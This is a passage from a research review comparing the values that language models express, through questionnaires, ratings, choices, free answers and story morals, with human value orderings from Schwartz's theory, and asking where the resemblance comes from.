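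Most of the models showed little or no circular structure in their answers about values when they had no assigned role, but a clear one when the researchers had them answer as twenty kinds of people. The differences between the simulated people come from the prompt, and the model contributes its knowledge of how such people tend to answer.

Rozen and colleagues also describe why human values might become organised. People who care about two conflicting goals may feel stress when they have to choose between them, and over time their values can become more consistent. A text can present both sides of a conflict without any such stress. A model could therefore have learned the pattern from people without having anything like the process that produces it in them.

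The distinction between a model's own values and its knowledge of people's values affects what one can predict. This holds even if a model has no self apart from the roles it plays, as Kovač and colleagues suggest, and its knowledge of people is the only structure to find. If the model's own values formed a circle, anything that made it care more about achievement, such as a long conversation about careers, should make it care less about benevolence, even when it isn't playing a role. Value anchors don't test whether this happens.

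The demographic prompts come a little closer to showing a value structure that belongs to the model, because they mention no values. Their misfits at temperature 0 ranged from 0.19 to 0.53, which is better than chance but worse than with anchors. These results are still not evidence of such a structure, because knowledge of how a young musician's values tend to differ from an elderly farmer's could produce them.

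### Ten prompts and a more human mix

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, extended the method to newer models and asked whether the proportions of different personas matter. The study shares an author with the earlier one, so it isn't an independent replication. It covers seven models with freely available weights, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and uses the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure the original ten values.

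The prompts are longer than the earlier anchors. The prompt for power tells the model to imagine being a person who greatly values power, then adds a sentence about status, prestige and control over people and resources. In a first test, the models answered yes or no to statements about personality, politics and ethics. Qwen3-235B's pattern of agreement under conservation prompts correlated negatively with its pattern under openness prompts, and the same held for self-enhancement and self-transcendence. These patterns appeared only partly when the researchers gave just the name of the value, so the descriptions, which come from Schwartz's definitions, supply some of the structure.

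Each model answered the questionnaire 100 times under each prompt. Yehudai and colleagues then drew simulated populations from these answers in different proportions. Equal shares for all ten values are unrealistic, since hardly anybody puts power first, so they took the shares from the analysis of the European Social Survey that sorted people by their top value. They used its upper figure of 53% for people without a single dominant value, and tried leaving these people out, spreading them evenly over the ten values, or letting the model answer for them without a value prompt.

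The similarity score is 1 minus the Procrustes misfit, although the scores are labeled correlations in the table. Ten randomly scattered points would score about 0.17 on average. The average over the seven models was 0.79 with equal shares, 0.81 without the people who had no dominant value, 0.82 with those people spread evenly, and 0.83 with the unprompted model answering for them. That last mix scored highest for six of the seven models.

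Yehudai and colleagues conclude that a model without a value prompt is the best stand-in for people without a dominant value. The gain over equal shares is real but small. The choice of model mattered about three times as much, with average scores ranging from 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.87 for Mixtral-8x7B, and larger models did not consistently do better. The unprompted answers may also have improved the map for a reason other than their resemblance to people without a dominant value, because any large group whose averages differ from everyone else's on several values makes those values correlate.

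The figure of 53% may also be too high for some countries, such as Sweden, where the European analysis left far fewer people unclassified.

### Links between values and behaviour

A simulated population could reproduce the circle of values and still fail to predict anything else, so the same study gave the models five further questionnaires, on a charity game, donations to different causes, helpfulness, everyday behaviour and personality traits. For each questionnaire, the researchers calculated the correlation between each value and each behaviour across the simulated people, then correlated these results with the corresponding human figures.

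| Questionnaire | Average agreement with the human pattern (seven models) |
|---|---|
| Charity game | 0.78 |
| Everyday behaviour | 0.73 |
| Personality traits | 0.64 |
| Donations to nine kinds of cause | 0.45 |
| Helpfulness | 0.39 |

Agreement was highest for Qwen3-235B, at 0.68 on average, while Llama 3 8B scored −0.04 on helpfulness. In these results, a value prompt shapes answers well beyond the value questionnaire, in roughly the directions found in people. But the "behaviour" was also measured by questionnaire, so a model that plays someone devoted to nature and says it would donate to an environmental group has only stayed in its role.

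Some of the human figures also rest on little data. Those for the charity game come from 46 Israeli business students, and helpfulness yields a single score, so the comparison there involves only ten pairs of numbers. Yehudai and colleagues report statistically significant agreement for most settings, but they test whether the average over 100 resamplings of the simulated data differs from zero. With that many resamplings, even weak agreement will usually be significant. The human-informed mix also lost its advantage here, doing slightly worse than equal shares.

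In another experiment, the researchers replaced the description of the value with a completed questionnaire, so the model had to infer the person's priorities from the ratings. Average agreement with the human links between values and behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did as well with the ratings (0.68) as with the description (0.66), whereas Qwen3-235B dropped from 0.56 to 0.17. Some models can apparently infer a person's full set of values from questionnaire answers, which is further evidence that they have learned how people's values relate to each other.

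### Repeated answers are not a population

If the anchors supply the differences between simulated people, then many runs without anchors should not reproduce the human structure. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models and 35 people. The people sorted 140 moral statements by priority into nine columns, with a fixed number of places in each. This method, called a Q-sort, forces people to choose because they can't rate everything as important. The models ranked the same statements, and a program assigned them to the columns.

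The researchers found three shared viewpoints among the 35 people and used them to build a map of the statements. For each model, they built a map from the differences between ten repeated rankings. The highest Procrustes similarity between a model's map and the human map was 0.37 (1 is a perfect match), for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same ranking every time, with an average correlation of 0.997 between runs, but its similarity to the human map was only 0.07. Two Qwen3 models repeated their rankings exactly, so there were no differences from which to build a map.

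The low scores are weaker evidence about the models' knowledge of values, because differences between people reflect different outlooks while differences between repeated runs reflect chance, and the two need not have the same structure. Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average ranking with its best-matching human viewpoint, and the median correlation was only 0.14. The value questionnaires produced high rank correlations, but this task is much harder to answer consistently. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at 0.7. A ranking that depends so heavily on wording can't match any human order well. Averaging many statements into ten values would probably cancel some of the noise.

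Models differ from people in their average answers as well as in how much their answers vary. In the World Values Survey comparison by Zhang and colleagues, many models' answers varied less than any nation's, but about 92% of the squared distance between models and nations came from differences in their averages. The rest came from differences in how the answers varied. Giving such a model more varied personas would therefore not be enough unless it also moved the averages. The study's doubtful value labels make the size of the gap uncertain.

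### Value factors from the models' own answers

All the studies with anchors measured the models' answers against Schwartz's categories, so they could not find values outside them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, tried to derive the categories from what models write. They adapted an old method in psychology, in which researchers collect a language's words for values, ask people to rate them, and look for groups of words whose ratings correlate.

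They used language models to find value words in a large collection of model-written text. Removing near-duplicates left 123 values, including equity, adventure and punctuality. For each value, they wrote one question asking for advice, such as whether to choose a career one loves or one that pays well. They gave 33 models 21 prompts each, making 693 simulated respondents. The prompts were the 20 anchors from Rozen and colleagues, reworded, and a default prompt calling the model a helpful assistant. Another language model scored the respondents' answers for all 123 values, and a principal component analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, produced five factors.

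The five groups of values are social responsibility (values such as equity, empathy and teamwork), risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence (confidence, achievement) and rationality (objectivity, logic). Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking.

Ye and colleagues argue that this system describes language models better than Schwartz's does. Their main evidence is a confirmatory factor analysis on data they had set aside. The five factors scored 0.68 on the comparative fit index, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad categories and 0.23 for his ten values. Researchers usually want at least 0.90, so none of the systems fits well. On the root mean square error of approximation, another common index where lower is better, the five factors did slightly worse than both of Schwartz's groupings (0.12 against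 0.10 and 0.11).

The comparison also put Schwartz's theory at a disadvantage. Ye and colleagues used a language model to assign each of the 123 value words to the Schwartz value closest in meaning, even words such as punctuality that have no obvious place in his theory.

They also scored the same answers for Schwartz's ten values and correlated these with the five factors:

| Basic value | Social responsibility | Risk-taking | Rule-following | Self-competence | Rationality |
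|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Stimulation | 0.04 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.31 | −0.10 |
| Hedonism | −0.30 | 0.49 | −0.32 | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| Achievement | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Power | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Security | 0.32 | −0.78 | 0.62 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| Conformity | −0.12 | −0.72 | 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Tradition | 0.19 | −0.57 | 0.36 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
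| Benevolence | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Universalism | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

The overlap is partial but far from random. Risk-taking reproduces one of the two axes of Schwartz's circle almost completely. Self-direction, stimulation and hedonism correlate positively with risk-taking, and security, conformity and tradition correlate negatively. The other axis is much weaker. Benevolence and universalism correlate positively with social responsibility, as expected, but power opposes it only mildly and achievement does not oppose it at all. Achievement and power are neighbours on the human circle but have little in common here.

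Rationality has no close equivalent among Schwartz's values; the nearest is universalism, at 0.47. Ye and colleagues see this as a real difference between models and people. It may have more to do with the task, since the models were giving advice, and people want advice to be objective, logical and neutral. Ye and colleagues also used anchors that had each model answer as an AI assistant with a certain desire, whereas Rozen and colleagues had models answer as people. A population of assistants may not need to organise its values the way a population of people does.

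Another difficulty is that the differences among the 693 respondents come from both the 21 prompts and the 33 models, which range from half a billion parameters to GPT-4. A factor such as social responsibility could partly separate models that write careful, well-rounded advice from models that don't. Calculating the factors separately for each model, across its 21 prompts, would show whether they describe how values relate within a model or how models differ from one another.

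## Choices, advice and stories

People ask chatbots whether to leave a job or what to do about a friend who takes drugs, and the advice they get favours some values over others. Most users never ask a chatbot to rate values. Several studies therefore give models situations of this kind and infer a ranking of values from the replies that models endorse, choose or write. These studies are closer to ordinary use than the questionnaires, but someone has to decide which value each reply reflects.

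### Advice that people and models both rated

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) based that decision on the statistics of human answers. They started with 104 requests for advice. Half were opening messages that users sent to chatbots, and the rest came from the newspaper column Dear Abby and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote five different replies to each request.

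Next, 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and filled in the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. About 46 people rated each reply. A reply became an item for a value if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with how much the raters cared about that value. For example, a student asked whether to stay friends with someone who had started using drugs, and one reply suggested bringing in a trusted adult. Its ratings correlated 0.53 with how much raters valued conformity.

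Han and colleagues chose this method because they distrusted labels that come from reading a text. They took 20 texts each from two older benchmarks, ValueNet and FULCRA, and had 40 people rate each one. The label matched the value that correlated with the ratings for only one ValueNet text and two FULCRA texts. ValueNet labelled "I bought her gifts from Amazon Prime" as universalism, but people who valued universalism were less likely to say they would do this. When they asked GPT-4o to write replies that expressed a particular value, only 9 of 80 correlated with the intended value.

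These samples are small, and a mismatch doesn't prove a label is wrong. A text can clearly praise equality and still appeal just as much to people with different priorities, because nearly everyone approves of equality.

Between February and April 2025, Han and colleagues put the same rating question to 44 models, in three wordings and with the answer options in two orders. They centred the scores and report that most models favoured benevolence, security and self-direction, and gave less weight to power, achievement and tradition. Their main table prints the scores of 27 models, which give these averages:

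| Basic value | Average score, 27 models | Rank | Rank in 2001 (general samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 0.31 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Universalism | 0.27 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Security | 0.26 | 4 | 4 |
| Stimulation | 0.07 | 5 | 8 |
| Conformity | 0.05 | 6 | 5 |
| Hedonism | −0.10 | 7 | 7 |
| Power | −0.16 | 8 | 10 |
| Achievement | −0.26 | 9 | 6 |
| Tradition | −0.35 | 10 | 9 |

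The squared rank differences add up to 24.5, so the rank correlation (ρ) is 0.85, slightly above the figure for a typical national sample of students. The top four values match the human order almost exactly, but the bottom of the ranking differs. Power comes last in nearly every human sample, but it had the lowest score in only 2 of the 27 models. Tradition was lowest in 16 and achievement in 8.

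The items may explain this. One reply to the question "What is love?" described love as emotional connection that needs constant nurturing. Raters' agreement with it correlated +0.33 with power and −0.31 with benevolence. Agreement with another reply, which told a lonely person to get back in touch with family and old friends, correlated +0.49 with achievement and +0.37 with power. A model that agrees with these harmless replies is scored as valuing power.

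Some of these correlations are probably due to chance. Han and colleagues tested 520 replies against ten values, which makes 5,200 correlations. If none of them were real, about 260 (5%) would still be statistically significant, and the researchers found 549. They point out that replies correlated with several values tend to correlate with neighbours on Schwartz's circle, as the theory predicts. But the participants' own value scores already have that pattern, so a reply that correlated with power by chance would probably correlate negatively with benevolence too.

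The models also differ in ways the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ten scores all lay between −0.03 and 0.07, so the order of its values means very little. Larger models in the same family usually spread their scores more widely. Models that reason at length before answering scored higher on benevolence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, rose from 0.65 to 0.95 when it used its reasoning mode.

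Han and colleagues also tried to change GPT-4o's values by prompting. Telling it to prioritise universalism, power, hedonism or self-direction raised that value more than any other. Telling it to prioritise benevolence raised benevolence by only 0.11 but security by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o doesn't understand benevolence deeply. The test items could equally be at fault, since some ordinary kind advice counts against benevolence.

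### The same situations asked four ways

Value Portrait uses one kind of question, a rating. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, gave models the same situations in several forms to see whether the inferred values stay the same. They used 5,144 situations from four test banks. One was Value Portrait. The others contain dilemmas about AI systems (AIRiskDilemmas), everyday life (DailyDilemmas) and simple moral choices (MoralChoice). The researchers ran 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings, all with freely available weights. They call their four kinds of question L0 to L3:

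- L0 is the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has no connection to the situations.
- L1 shows the model one ready-made reply at a time and asks how similar it is to the model's own thoughts.
- L2 shows two replies and asks the model to choose one, then repeats the question with the replies in the opposite order.
- L3 shows only the situation and asks for a short answer saying what should be done and why.

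To identify the values expressed in the replies for L1 to L3, the researchers had a language model pick out the value-related statements in each text. A second model, ValueLlama, then judged whether each statement supported or opposed each of Schwartz's ten values. A tested model that favored replies supporting security, in its ratings or choices, got a higher security score. The table gives the resulting value rankings, averaged over configurations, and their rank correlations with human data.

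| Basic value | People, 2001 | L0: questionnaire (14 configurations) | L1: ratings (18) | L2: choices (23) | L3: free answers (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 2.5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Security | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conformity | 5 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Achievement | 6 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Hedonism | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
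| Stimulation | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Tradition | 9 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Power | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| ρ with the 2001 order | | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| ρ with the newer human medians | | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The questionnaire gives the most human-like order by either standard. The other three orders do no better than placing benevolence first, tradition ninth and power tenth and guessing the rest, which scores 0.66 on average. Much of the difference comes from universalism, which falls from second in the questionnaire to sixth or ninth in the others, and conformity, which rises from ninth to the top three. This may be partly because most of the situations involve a few people who know each other, so the replies have more to do with keeping the peace than with the welfare of humanity or nature.

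The columns come from different sets of models, because many configurations didn't answer in the required format. Nearly all the configurations behind L1 had been trained to follow instructions, while 14 of the 34 behind L3 had not. So the question may not explain the whole difference between two columns.

It is fairer to compare the orders that a single model produces in two formats. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, 0.44 between ratings and free answers, and 0.04 between the questionnaire and free answers. In the 14 models where this last comparison was possible, a model's questionnaire order barely predicted the order inferred from its own writing.

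Ratings and choices use the same ready-made replies with the same value scores, which probably raises their agreement. The free answers are harder to measure because ValueLlama found no value in about 47% of them, and noisy scores lower any correlation. Chetvergov and colleagues treat the comparison between the values in ratings and those in free answers as unsettled, because none of the configurations met their coverage requirement for it.

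Some differences between scores are also tiny. In the L1 column, security, tradition and self-direction are within 0.001 of one another. If self-direction came third, security fourth and tradition fifth, ρ with the 2001 order would rise from 0.50 to 0.60.

For 10 of the 17 configurations with enough data, a model's ratings reliably predicted its later choices in all four banks, a result that doesn't depend on any value labels. In those ten, the median model picked the reply it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, so the ratings predict choices only loosely.

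Order effects were smaller but widespread. All 18 configurations that qualified for the test favoured either the first or the second option, and one chose the first about 66% of the time. A value ranking based on replies shown in only one order would therefore partly reflect their position.

Chetvergov and colleagues also had models choose between their own earlier free-form answer and each ready-made reply. All 17 qualifying configurations preferred their own answer, usually by a wide margin, even when the values inferred from it differed from those inferred from their ratings. Style, length or level of detail might explain this preference just as well as values could. If so, they could also influence choices between ready-made replies.

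The same model can give very different results in different formats. When asked for help during a marriage breakdown, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a reply about personal growth and a support network, but it preferred a different reply in every direct comparison. Its free answer recommended a divorce attorney and a plan for regaining control. Across all the situations, its two highest values were stimulation and benevolence in ratings, self-direction and benevolence in choices, and security and achievement in free answers.

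### Which conflicts a test poses

A value ranking based on dilemmas also depends on which values are paired. Suppose a model always prefers benevolence to universalism, universalism to achievement, and achievement to power. If a test only pairs benevolence with universalism and achievement with power, the model will choose benevolence and achievement every time. Ranking values by how often the model chooses them would then put achievement above universalism, although the model prefers universalism.

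Statistical methods such as the Bradley–Terry model correct for this by accounting for the strength of each value's opponents. They work only if the dilemmas connect all the values, directly or through others. In the example, no dilemma links the first pair of values to the second, so no calculation can recover the language model's full order.

Choices also depend on the stakes. Someone who values security highly may still give up a small safety precaution to rescue a friend. A set of dilemmas in which the safety risks happen to be grave will make security look important. Every model made the same choices in the mental health dilemmas that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues wrote, so those results couldn't be used to rank the models.

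The four test banks in STONIC produced different value rankings. In free answers to the AI dilemmas, security ranked first and achievement was a distant second. Security also ranked first in the moral choices, followed by conformity. Conformity and benevolence were almost level at the top in the everyday dilemmas, and benevolence ranked first in Value Portrait's requests for advice. Chetvergov and colleagues gave each bank equal weight, so Value Portrait's 104 situations counted as much as the 3,000 AI dilemmas. This prevents the largest bank from deciding the result, but a different selection of banks would have produced a different order.

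These differences don't make the order meaningless, since people's choices also vary with the situation. But models should be compared with people who faced the same situations, and the 2001 order comes from people who rated abstract values. Han and colleagues' ratings could be a better standard, because people and models judged the same replies. One could centre both sets of ratings and compare the two orders.

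### How often and how strongly

Free text is also hard to interpret. A model that mentions achievement more often than universalism doesn't necessarily value it more, because how often a value comes up depends heavily on the subject. A doctor mentions illness all day without valuing it, and a devoted parent may spend the day writing emails about invoices without mentioning their children. People also bring up values to reject them, as when someone warns a friend against chasing status. Importance in Schwartz's sense is relative and shows in what people give up for a value, which a count of mentions doesn't measure.

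For the free answers in STONIC, the researchers report separately how often ValueLlama detected each value and how strongly the text supported it when it did, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score in the L3 column above is roughly the product of these two measures.

| Basic value | Detected in | Rank | Support when detected | Rank | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 28.5% | 1 | 0.30 | 9 | 5 |
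| Achievement | 20.6% | 2 | 0.66 | 6 | 4 |
| Conformity | 17.0% | 3 | 0.81 | 4 | 3 |
| Security | 16.7% | 4 | 0.84 | 3 | 2 |
| Benevolence | 16.1% | 5 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Stimulation | 9.6% | 6 | 0.61 | 7 | 6 |
| Tradition | 8.2% | 7 | 0.78 | 5 | 7 |
| Hedonism | 7.1% | 8 | 0.52 | 8 | 8 |
| Power | 6.8% | 9 | −0.03 | 10 | 10 |
| Universalism | 4.5% | 10 | 0.96 | 1 | 9 |
| ρ with the 2001 order | | 0.37 | | 0.60 | 0.58 |

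The models rarely brought up universalism but almost always endorsed it when they did, so it ranks last by frequency and first by strength of support. They often discussed self-direction, the value of independence, but supported it only mildly, perhaps because giving advice on a dilemma often means weighing one person's freedom against other people's needs. Neither ranking is definitive, because frequency depends partly on what the situations are about, and strength of support doesn't show whether a model would put one value ahead of another.

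### Errors in labelling

The choice of labelling program matters just as much. Chetvergov and colleagues scored the same free answers with five programs. All five put security among the top three values. But ValueLlama put universalism in the bottom two, while another classifier, applied to the same extracted statements, put it in the top three. Only two programs put power in the bottom two. The other three put tradition there, along with achievement or stimulation.

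The researchers also had three people label each of 200 answers. The annotators agreed only moderately. A program based on FULCRA came closest to their majority view, though the researchers could check it on only 91 of the answers. This program ranked benevolence, security and self-direction highest.

Largely the same team studied such errors in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026). They asked language models to name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value. Two models had assigned the reference labels, and the researchers kept only texts on which both agreed. Two people then labelled every text independently. At least one of them confirmed the reference label for 95% of the texts, but they agreed with each other on only 62.4%.

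Across 20 model runs, the first answer was correct 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among the top three answers 89.2% of the time. In about half of the errors, the model chose a neighbouring value on the circle, compared with about a quarter expected from random errors with the same general biases.

Many of the models' labelling errors went mostly in one direction, which distorts a ranking more than random confusion would. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. The models also labelled 16.5% of the conformity texts as security (1.9% in reverse) and 13.7% of the tradition texts as conformity (2.3% in reverse).

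To see the effect on a ranking, take a collection in which 20% of the texts express universalism and 15% express benevolence. The models recognised 47.5% of universalism texts and 81.8% of benevolence texts. Ignoring errors from the other eight values, the labelled shares would be:

universalism = 0.475 × 20% + 0.029 × 15% ≈ 9.9%

benevolence = 0.818 × 15% + 0.295 × 20% ≈ 18.2%

The more common value now looks barely half as common as the other. Chetvergov and colleagues found a similar shift in broader categories, where the labels overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0 and self-transcendence by 1.8.

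This could matter for the STONIC results, where universalism came ninth in free answers. If it belonged in second place and the other values kept their order, ρ with the 2001 order would rise from 0.58 to 0.87. The labelling study didn't test ValueLlama on those answers, so this is only a hypothetical calculation. The study also used a single Russian prompt that listed the values without defining them, and definitions might reduce the errors. But it only included texts on which two models had already agreed, so ordinary text may be harder to label.

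### Lessons drawn from stories

A labelling error distorts the comparison less if it affects human and model texts alike. *Lessons Without Borders?* applies the same labels to both. The researchers translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Speakers of these languages wrote 588 morals for the stories. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote one moral for every story in every language, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. Both models then labelled the values in all the morals, and a moral could express several values or none.

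| Basic value | Human morals (GPT-4o's labels) | GPT-4o's morals | Gemini's morals | Human morals (Gemini's labels) | GPT-4o's morals | Gemini's morals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17.3% | 44.9% | 24.0% | 65.1% | 73.0% | 70.4% |
| Self-direction | 16.2% | 42.9% | 33.2% | 42.0% | 64.8% | 61.7% |
| Universalism | 13.9% | 29.1% | 17.3% | 25.5% | 39.8% | 36.2% |
| Benevolence | 12.9% | 33.2% | 26.5% | 29.3% | 41.3% | 38.8% |
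| Conformity | 6.8% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 24.3% | 26.5% | 28.1% |
| Stimulation | 5.3% | 9.7% | 3.6% | 12.6% | 16.3% | 12.8% |
| Achievement | 3.6% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 14.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Hedonism | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Power | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Tradition | 1.2% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 7.7% |

The four values that are most common in human morals are even more common in the models' morals, whichever model does the labelling. Power and hedonism, which are rare in human morals, are even rarer in the models'. *Lessons Without Borders?* also describes achievement as under-represented, but its figures support this in only one of the four comparisons. In the other three, achievement is slightly more common in the models' morals.

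The order of the values hardly changes. With GPT-4o's labels, the human order correlates 0.95 with the order in GPT-4o's morals and 0.88 with the order in Gemini's. With Gemini's labels, the correlations are 0.99 and 1.00, respectively. Both models exaggerate the human pattern but keep its order, much as the chatbots did when Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave them a questionnaire.

The human morals are also a useful check on other studies of text. The order of values in morals that people wrote correlates only 0.84 with the 2001 order using GPT-4o's labels, and 0.87 using Gemini's. Security comes first with both, although it ranks fourth in the questionnaires. Stories often involve danger, so their lessons often concern safety. People's own writing doesn't reproduce the questionnaire order exactly, so a model's writing shouldn't be expected to either.

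Part of the difference in frequency may come from style. GPT-4o labelled 35.9% of the human morals as expressing none of the ten values, compared with 2.6% of the models' morals. People wrote things like "Fate always finds you", while GPT-4o tended to name its principles, as in "Selfless love and willingness to sacrifice matter more than survival". A moral that names its principle is easier to label, even if the writer doesn't care more about that principle. The researchers also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like AI output. That was sensible because people paid to write online often use chatbots, but it probably removed some of the most conventional human answers and widened the gap.

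The models' morals for a given story varied less across languages than the human ones did. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's morals in 12 of the 14 languages. Readers still preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, including people from their own country.

### Conversations with real users

All these studies set models a task. Value counts from conversations with real users would better reflect how people use these systems, but Value Portrait doesn't provide them because it took users' opening messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations and discarded the chatbots' replies.

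In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to identify the values it had expressed in roughly 300,000 real conversations from February 2025. They found more than 3,000 values, the most common being helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness.

Only part of this list fits Schwartz's theory. Helpfulness looks like benevolence, and "helpful" is one of the benevolence items in the Schwartz Value Survey, but benevolence means caring for people one is close to, while a chatbot helps strangers because that is its job. Clarity and thoroughness describe good work and match none of the ten values, much like the rationality factor that Ye and colleagues found in models' advice. Transparency has no obvious place either. Ranking the ten values by these counts would leave out the majority of the most common entries, and the ranking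 would depend on how the researcher classified the doubtful ones.

Even a complete mapping would count mentions, which depend partly on what users ask for. Most users want help with a task, and a chatbot that writes code all day will show thoroughness far more often than kindness. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing replies to the same requests. Dear Abby and the Reddit forum's members answered many of the people who wrote to them, so a study could label the values in those replies and in models' replies to the same letters and posts.

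## Where the resemblance could come from

Language models that fill in a value questionnaire mostly rank benevolence and universalism near the top and power at the bottom, much as people do. This resemblance has three plausible explanations.

On the text account, models learn the order from what people write, so a base model, trained only to predict text, should already show it. On the training account, the order comes from instruction training, because developers reward helpful, tolerant and unassertive answers. It should then appear or strengthen after that training, and probably end up stronger than it is in people. On the approval account, a model detects a questionnaire and gives the answers people approve of, so the order should weaken when the questions no longer look like a test.

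| Account | Base model | After instruction training | Disguised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Human order already present | Little change | Same order |
| Training | Weak order or none | Clear order, with universalism above human levels and power below | Same order |
| Approval | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Weaker order, with disapproved values rising |

More than one of these accounts can be true, because the text and training accounts are about when a model acquires the order, while the approval account is about the conditions under which the model shows it.

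### Values in written text

Rozen and colleagues suggest that models may learn value profiles while they learn to predict text. They cite research that detected values in newspaper articles and social media posts, including Bardi, Calogero and Mullen (2008), who tested a lexicon of value words, and Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020), who built a dictionary for finding references to Schwartz's values. According to Rozen and colleagues, the values in these texts didn't necessarily relate to one another as Schwartz's theory predicts. They suspect this is partly because most of these studies looked for words, while a language model also takes context into account.

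Such studies support a weak version of the text account, since they show that written text carries information about values. They are poor evidence about the order of values, because the number of times a text mentions a value doesn't measure how important the value is to the writer. The lessons that people drew from stories are better evidence for the account, because the order of values in them was fairly similar to the 2001 order. But people say what they approve of when they write such lessons, and training text also includes computer code, advertisements and quarrels. A direct test would measure the values in a model's training text and compare them with the model's ranking.

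Reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during its training, provide better evidence that some value preferences exist before instruction training. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on people's judgements of answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models, some built from Meta's Llama and the others from Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

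The Llama group gave relatively high ranks to words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", and the Gemma group to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The difference remained when the developer and the human judgements were the same. It also appeared in the probabilities that the base versions of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 nouns.

The preferences existed before instruction training, which supports the idea that the resemblance comes from human text. But two base models that had both learned from huge amounts of human text had different preferences, so human text doesn't produce one fixed order. Agency also matches Schwartz's values only loosely, since it covers freedom and success as well as power.

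The results from the six pre-chatbot models that Pellert and colleagues tested also count against a simple version of the account, but these models were much smaller than current ones and may have learned too little.

### Before and after instruction training

The most direct way to test the training account is to compare a base model with its instruction-trained version. Chetvergov and colleagues did this for 13 model families in their STONIC study, using free answers to situations. The table shows each value's average score across all models with usable answers, and how that score changed between the base and instruction-trained versions.

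| Basic value | Average score | Median change | Families in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.151 | −0.002 | 4 of 13 |
| Security | 0.148 | −0.022 | 6 of 13 |
| Conformity | 0.135 | 0.000 | 6 of 13 |
| Achievement | 0.134 | −0.025 | 4 of 13 |
| Self-direction | 0.090 | −0.007 | 6 of 13 |
| Stimulation | 0.072 | +0.002 | 7 of 13 |
| Tradition | 0.060 | +0.004 | 7 of 13 |
| Hedonism | 0.044 | +0.004 | 9 of 13 |
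| Universalism | 0.043 | −0.010 | 5 of 13 |
| Power | 0.000 | −0.004 | 6 of 13 |

Instruction training did not consistently raise universalism and benevolence or lower power across model families. Universalism rose in only five families and benevolence in four, while power rose in six. Tossing a coin for each family could easily produce these counts.

Although the median is near zero, instruction training changed some models a good deal, in different directions. Achievement was the leading value in the free answers of Llama 3 8B's base version, at 0.224. After instruction training it was no longer among the top two, so its score was at most 0.162. In GigaChat 3.1, benevolence fell from 0.230 to at most 0.123.

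The larger problem is that the human order shows most clearly on questionnaires, and base models rarely answer in the required format. Of the 15 base configurations, only Granite 3.3 8B gave usable ratings for more than 1% of the ready-made replies, and it did so for about a third of them. Chetvergov and colleagues don't claim that instruction training changes values, and their data don't show that it leaves values unchanged.

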